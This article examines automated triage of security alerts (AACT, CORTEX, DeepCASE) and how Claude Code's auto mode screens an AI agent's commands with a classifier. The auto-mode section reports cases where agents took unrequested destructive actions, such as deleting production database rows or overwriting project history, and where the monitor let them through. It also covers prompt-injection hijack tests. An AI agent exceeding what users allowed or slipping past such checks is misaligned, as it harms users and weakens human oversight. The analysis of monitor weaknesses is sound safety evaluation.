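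*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports a much worse result for DeepCASE on a public set of simulated attacks, where it caught only 67% of the malicious alerts. This is mainly because the paper counts as missed the alerts that DeepCASE left unscored, about 8,600 in each test, of which three-quarters were malicious. Excluding these, DeepCASE caught 93%. In a SOC, the unscored alerts would go to a person, so the higher figure is the fairer measure of the software's own errors.

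Grouping alerts reduces protection against mistakes. If an analyst wrongly labels a cluster harmless, the software repeats that decision for every later alert that matches. It also labels an attacker's activity harmless if that activity resembles a harmless cluster.

Analysts still have to decide which groups to open first, and software can be bad at this. *CT0* used a trained model to rank the 47,064 groups and assumed that analysts could review a quarter of them. The model's top quarter contained only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, while a random quarter would have contained about 25%. The model was given little information besides rule names and rough counts. Ranking the groups by their number of alerts put 42.4% of the attack-linked groups in the top quarter. That method is not a general solution either, because it ranks noisy attacks first and an intruder who sets off one alert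 last.

### Closing low-risk alerts automatically

AACT, a system built by Turcotte and colleagues, closes some alerts without human review. It runs at Sophos, which monitors other organisations' networks. For each new alert, AACT calculates how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Alerts count as similar if they report the same kind of behaviour, or if they come from the same customer and involve the same user, device or other item. A model combines these rates with other details, such as how long ago the customer last had this kind of alert, to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the new one. AACT closes alerts whose probability is below a chosen threshold and ranks the rest, giving each a score out of ten and the main reasons for it.

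In a six-month live test, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. It closed an estimated 1.36% of the alerts worth investigating, a share Turcotte and colleagues call the miss rate. In a dataset with 161,886 investigated alerts, the same rate would mean about 2,200 wrongly closed ones.

Most of those mistakes did little damage, because the same security event usually set off another alert that AACT passed on. In two cases there was no such alert, and the SOC learned of the incidents later. The developers evaluated their own system, and another company's customers might have different alerts. Still, the evaluation is much stronger evidence than a benchmark, because AACT made real decisions for half a year.

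In a separate test on alerts that the live system had not already closed, the model could remove another 34% with a miss rate of 1.5%. A higher threshold would save the SOC more work but lose more true alerts, which analysts would not see in their queue.

### Copying the reviewers' mistakes

Both missed incidents happened because AACT had learned from earlier alerts that analysts had wrongly labelled as harmless. Ndichu and colleagues warn that labels from tired analysts may contain the biases that automation should correct.

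A threshold can also make the copied error worse. Suppose 40 of 1,000 alerts of one kind were true, but analysts escalated only 20 of those and none of the false ones. The recorded escalation rate is then 2% instead of 4%. Software that closes every kind of alert with a rate below 3% will close all alerts of this kind, so it will miss every true one, while the analysts missed half. AACT uses more information than this, but the same thing can happen whenever past dismissals lower an alert's score.

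The published miss rate of 1.36% would not include such an error. Sophos estimates the rate by having human analysts review a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. If the analysts repeat their earlier mistake on the sample, they agree with AACT and the alert counts as correctly closed. The rate therefore measures disagreement between AACT and the analysts, and the share of real attacks that AACT closes could be higher.

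If AACT learned from its own closures, each closure would be evidence for closing the next similar alert, and analysts would see too few of those alerts to object. Turcotte and colleagues prevent this by removing these closures from the training data and drawing the sample from every category, so that people continue to judge even the kinds of alert AACT usually closes. They would also like to give more weight to labels from experienced analysts and labels on which several analysts agree.

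They consider deliberate manipulation a low risk because an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently enough for analysts to mislabel it, and would more likely try to avoid setting off an alert. Ndichu and colleagues are more worried, because an attacker who understands a filter can make an attack look benign, and few studies of filters in real use have tested this.

### LLM agents that investigate before closing

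*CORTEX* describes a system that gathers evidence instead of relying mainly on past decisions. One LLM agent chooses which of seven kinds of investigation an alert needs, such as one for a suspicious login or a newly created account. Other agents query the logs and user records, and a final agent writes a report with a verdict. CORTEX escalates the alert if any investigation recommends it.

CORTEX had a reported false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. It took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent, and used more than five times as much text. The test used recorded investigations from real SOCs, so CORTEX closed no live alerts, and the test did not measure any savings in staff time.

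They also do not report what share of the true alerts CORTEX lost. Its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and hit rate, rose from 0.66 to 0.78 for alerts that needed action. A system with a precision of 66% and a hit rate of 95% would score 0.78, but so would one with those two figures reversed. The first would lose one true alert in 20 and the second about one in three. A SOC would need to know which is closer before deciding whether to let CORTEX close alerts. The researchers also define the false positive rate in terms of alerts that the system called harmless, so it is unclear which errors are included in the 14.2%.

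*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* argues that automated triage has not yet reliably reduced both missed attacks and needless escalations. Its own benchmark is somewhat closer to real work because each system starts with one alert and has to search a working log system for evidence, as an analyst would. However, the logs are recorded, so no attacker can react to what the software does.

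Ndichu and colleagues found that only nine of the 87 core studies they examined used real SOC alerts or a system in operation, and only one covered more than one environment. They treat AACT as later supporting evidence, so it is not among the 87. They conclude that the research does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. They also found very few published failures, which makes the poor ranking result in *CT0* useful and the typical report of success somewhat less convincing.

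### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode lets an AI coding agent run most commands without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of permission:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
2. The agent may also edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review and undo those edits later.
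3. A classifier, which is itself an AI model, checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step, and can allow it after all. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence its decision, as it could with a human reviewer who reads an AI's write-up. However, this also gives the classifier less context. If the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

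When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops instead.

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Dangerous actions allowed, of 52 real ones | Data thefts allowed, of 1,000 artificial ones |
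|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the filter blocked, so it lowers the detection rate in the same way as a person who has to confirm every alert. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If ten out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and allow 0.7 dangerous ones on average. With both stages, those figures are 40 and 1.7. The second stage therefore avoids about 800 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action that gets through.

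The 17% comes from nine misses in only 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate from about 8% to 30%. These cases are still more informative than the artificial ones, because the agent was trying to help and its commands looked like reasonable steps. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

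### What the production data can show

Anthropic compared sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7, for example deleting rows from a production database. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

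The way the pipeline selects sessions could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, then 6.3% of the flagged sessions are seriously harmful. If it flags 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all 63, the share is 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode. People with risky work may prefer manual approval, which would make that mode look worse, while those who run long tasks unattended may prefer auto mode, which would make auto mode look worse.

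Another problem is that a model graded the sessions. The classifier's most common mistake is to label an action as permitted when the user gave no permission. If the grading model tends to make the same mistake, it will count some unrequested harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. Having people grade a sample without knowing which mode each session used would help settle this.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of attempts to hijack the agent through web pages and other content. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models provided nearly all of the protection.

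It may be more realistic to compare auto mode with what users do when approval becomes tedious. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands through automatically. Most of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, so it can check commands that users in a nominally manual mode no longer see.

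Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards compared with having a user read every request carefully. In its later post, the company reports that its paid testers stopped few dangerous commands, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes most sense if these reviews are rare enough for someone to do each one properly.

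### Acting first and asking a person to release

In a process plant, the strongest protection acts automatically. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes HSE guidance, written in 1997 after the Milford Haven explosion, that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm. If the pressure in a vessel rises, an alarm first gives the operator a chance to correct it. If the pressure reaches a higher limit, a separate safety system shuts a valve or stops the plant. People then find the cause and decide when it is safe to restart.

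This leaves the decision with a person but keeps the pressure under control while they make it, even if they need an hour. Chemical Processing's *Optimize Alarm Management* adds that plants can stop giving top priority to alarms about equipment that the automatic system already protects, which makes the alarm list easier to handle. But it also notes that a shutdown usually disrupts production far more than an operator's correction would, and that the safety system adds new alarms about its own faults.

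A SOC can do the same by isolating a suspicious laptop and letting an analyst release it. Let p be the precision of the alerts. If harm grows steadily with time, isolating first is better when:

p × damage per hour from an attack > (1 − p) × cost per hour of isolating a harmless computer

A longer wait increases both sides equally, so the waiting time drops out of the comparison. If 12% of alerts are true, isolating the laptop first is better when an hour of an attack does more than about seven times as much harm as an hour without the laptop. If only 1% are true, the attack has to do more than 99 times as much harm. Isolating first will often be the better choice for a laptop, but not for a hospital's patient records, which doctors may need immediately.

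Holding first has its own weaknesses. An attacker who learns what triggers an isolation can use it to disable computers, and a reviewer with many annoyed colleagues waiting may start releasing computers without checking them. People can also wrongly override the automatic system, as when the operators at Three Mile Island shut off pumps that it had correctly started. A plant or SOC therefore needs a release procedure that requires some evidence that the danger has passed.

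### Auditing a sample of closed alerts

When software closes alerts, people can check a random sample to find out how often it is wrong. If the share of closed alerts that are really true is m, the probability of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the sample has not ruled out with 95% confidence:

m ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a SOC checks 300 closed alerts at random and finds that all of them were harmless, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the closed alerts were true. If one of the 300 was a true alert, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. At six minutes per alert, the audit takes 30 hours.

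With an upper limit of 1%, if the software closed a million alerts that month, up to 10,000 true ones could be among them. A SOC that finds 100 attacks a month would learn very little from this. To show that the software wrongly closed no more than 100, the SOC would need to check about 30,000 closed alerts without finding a miss, which would take 3,000 hours. The audit has to be larger when real attacks are rarer.

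The formula also depends on the auditors always being right. If they recognise only 80% of true alerts, the limit for 300 clean checks rises from 1% to 1.25%. If some kind of attack always fools them, no number of checks will reveal it. Auditors should therefore have more time than the usual reviewer and access to records from other tools, and they should not see the software's verdict.

Sophos's sample is an example of such an audit in practice. It covers every category of alert instead of being purely random, which helps to find rare kinds that the software handles badly. This overrepresents rare categories, so the SOC has to weight the results by how common each category is before calculating an overall rate. An audit mostly measures misses and prevents few of them, since a check of 300 alerts in a million would on average find three in every 10,000 misses.

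### Planted alerts and second reviewers

Planted attacks measure the miss rate more directly, because the SOC knows which alerts are true. If it sends 300 known attacks through the whole system and none is closed, it can be 95% confident that the system misses no more than about 1% of attacks like these. Because every planted case is an attack and real attacks are rare, 300 planted cases provide far more information about misses than 300 randomly chosen closures. But the result covers only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant, and an audit can find a kind that nobody expected, so a SOC has reason to use both.

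Planted alerts can also keep reviewers attentive. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans and tell the screener afterwards. Reviewers miss fewer true cases when they see them more often, so planting alerts regularly might improve their work as well as measure it. Planting adds some workload, and someone outside the SOC might act on a test alert before anyone withdraws it. No experiment described here measured how planted alerts affect working security analysts.

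A second reviewer helps in different ways depending on whose agreement the SOC requires. Suppose each reviewer confirms 80% of true alerts and 10% of false ones, and they make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 10% |
| Both must agree to dismiss | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree to act | 64% | 1% |

With a second person in place of the AI, requiring both reviewers to dismiss an alert is the OR rule, and requiring both to act on it is the AND rule. The gains are smaller if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

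Checking every dismissal takes a lot of analyst time, because most alerts are dismissed. The SOC with five analysts, 40 alerts an hour and six minutes per alert ran at 80% of capacity. If analysts dismiss 36 of the 40 and a colleague has to repeat each of those reviews, the workload rises to 152% of capacity. The resulting backlog could delay the detection of more attacks than the second reviewer catches. Repeating the review only for a random sample of dismissals, or only for alerts about critical servers, avoids this backlog.

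### Whether people lose the skill to judge hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised an objection that applies to all arrangements in which software takes over routine cases. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including situations the designers could not foresee. The operator must then handle the hardest cases with less practice than before. Someone who has only been monitoring a system also has a poor understanding of its current state when they suddenly have to step in.

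Auto mode's fallback fits this description. A developer may leave an agent running for hours and come back to an approval request because the classifier has blocked three actions in a row. The session has probably already gone wrong, and the developer has to work out what the agent was doing, why it kept trying after being blocked, and whether the next command is safe.

One reply is that human-only resolution does not provide much useful practice either, because an analyst who dismisses hundreds of false alerts becomes quick at dismissing alerts. Automatic closure can leave a more instructive queue. In the Sophos dataset, analysts investigated 161,886 of 1.2 million alerts, or 13%. Among the alerts that AACT did not close, the share was 34%. Analysts working on the remaining queue therefore see serious cases more often, if the software has closed the right alerts.

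But analysts also learn what is normal on a particular network by handling routine alerts. Someone who has never seen the student tunnels at a university may not recognise an unusual one. Junior analysts traditionally learn this way before they investigate harder cases, so a SOC that automates all of their work will have to train its future experts differently. AACT also depends on those experts, because it learns from their decisions. If their judgement declines, the labels it is trained on get worse, and so do its results.

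The evidence from SOCs does not show how serious this is, because neither the AACT study nor the CORTEX study tested analysts' skills before and after automation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. A SOC could make the first part of its audit by having analysts investigate the sampled alerts without the AI's help. If ten analysts shared 300 alerts a month, each would get about three hours of practice. Nearly all of those alerts would be harmless, so analysts would still need planted cases and realistic exercises to practise on attacks.
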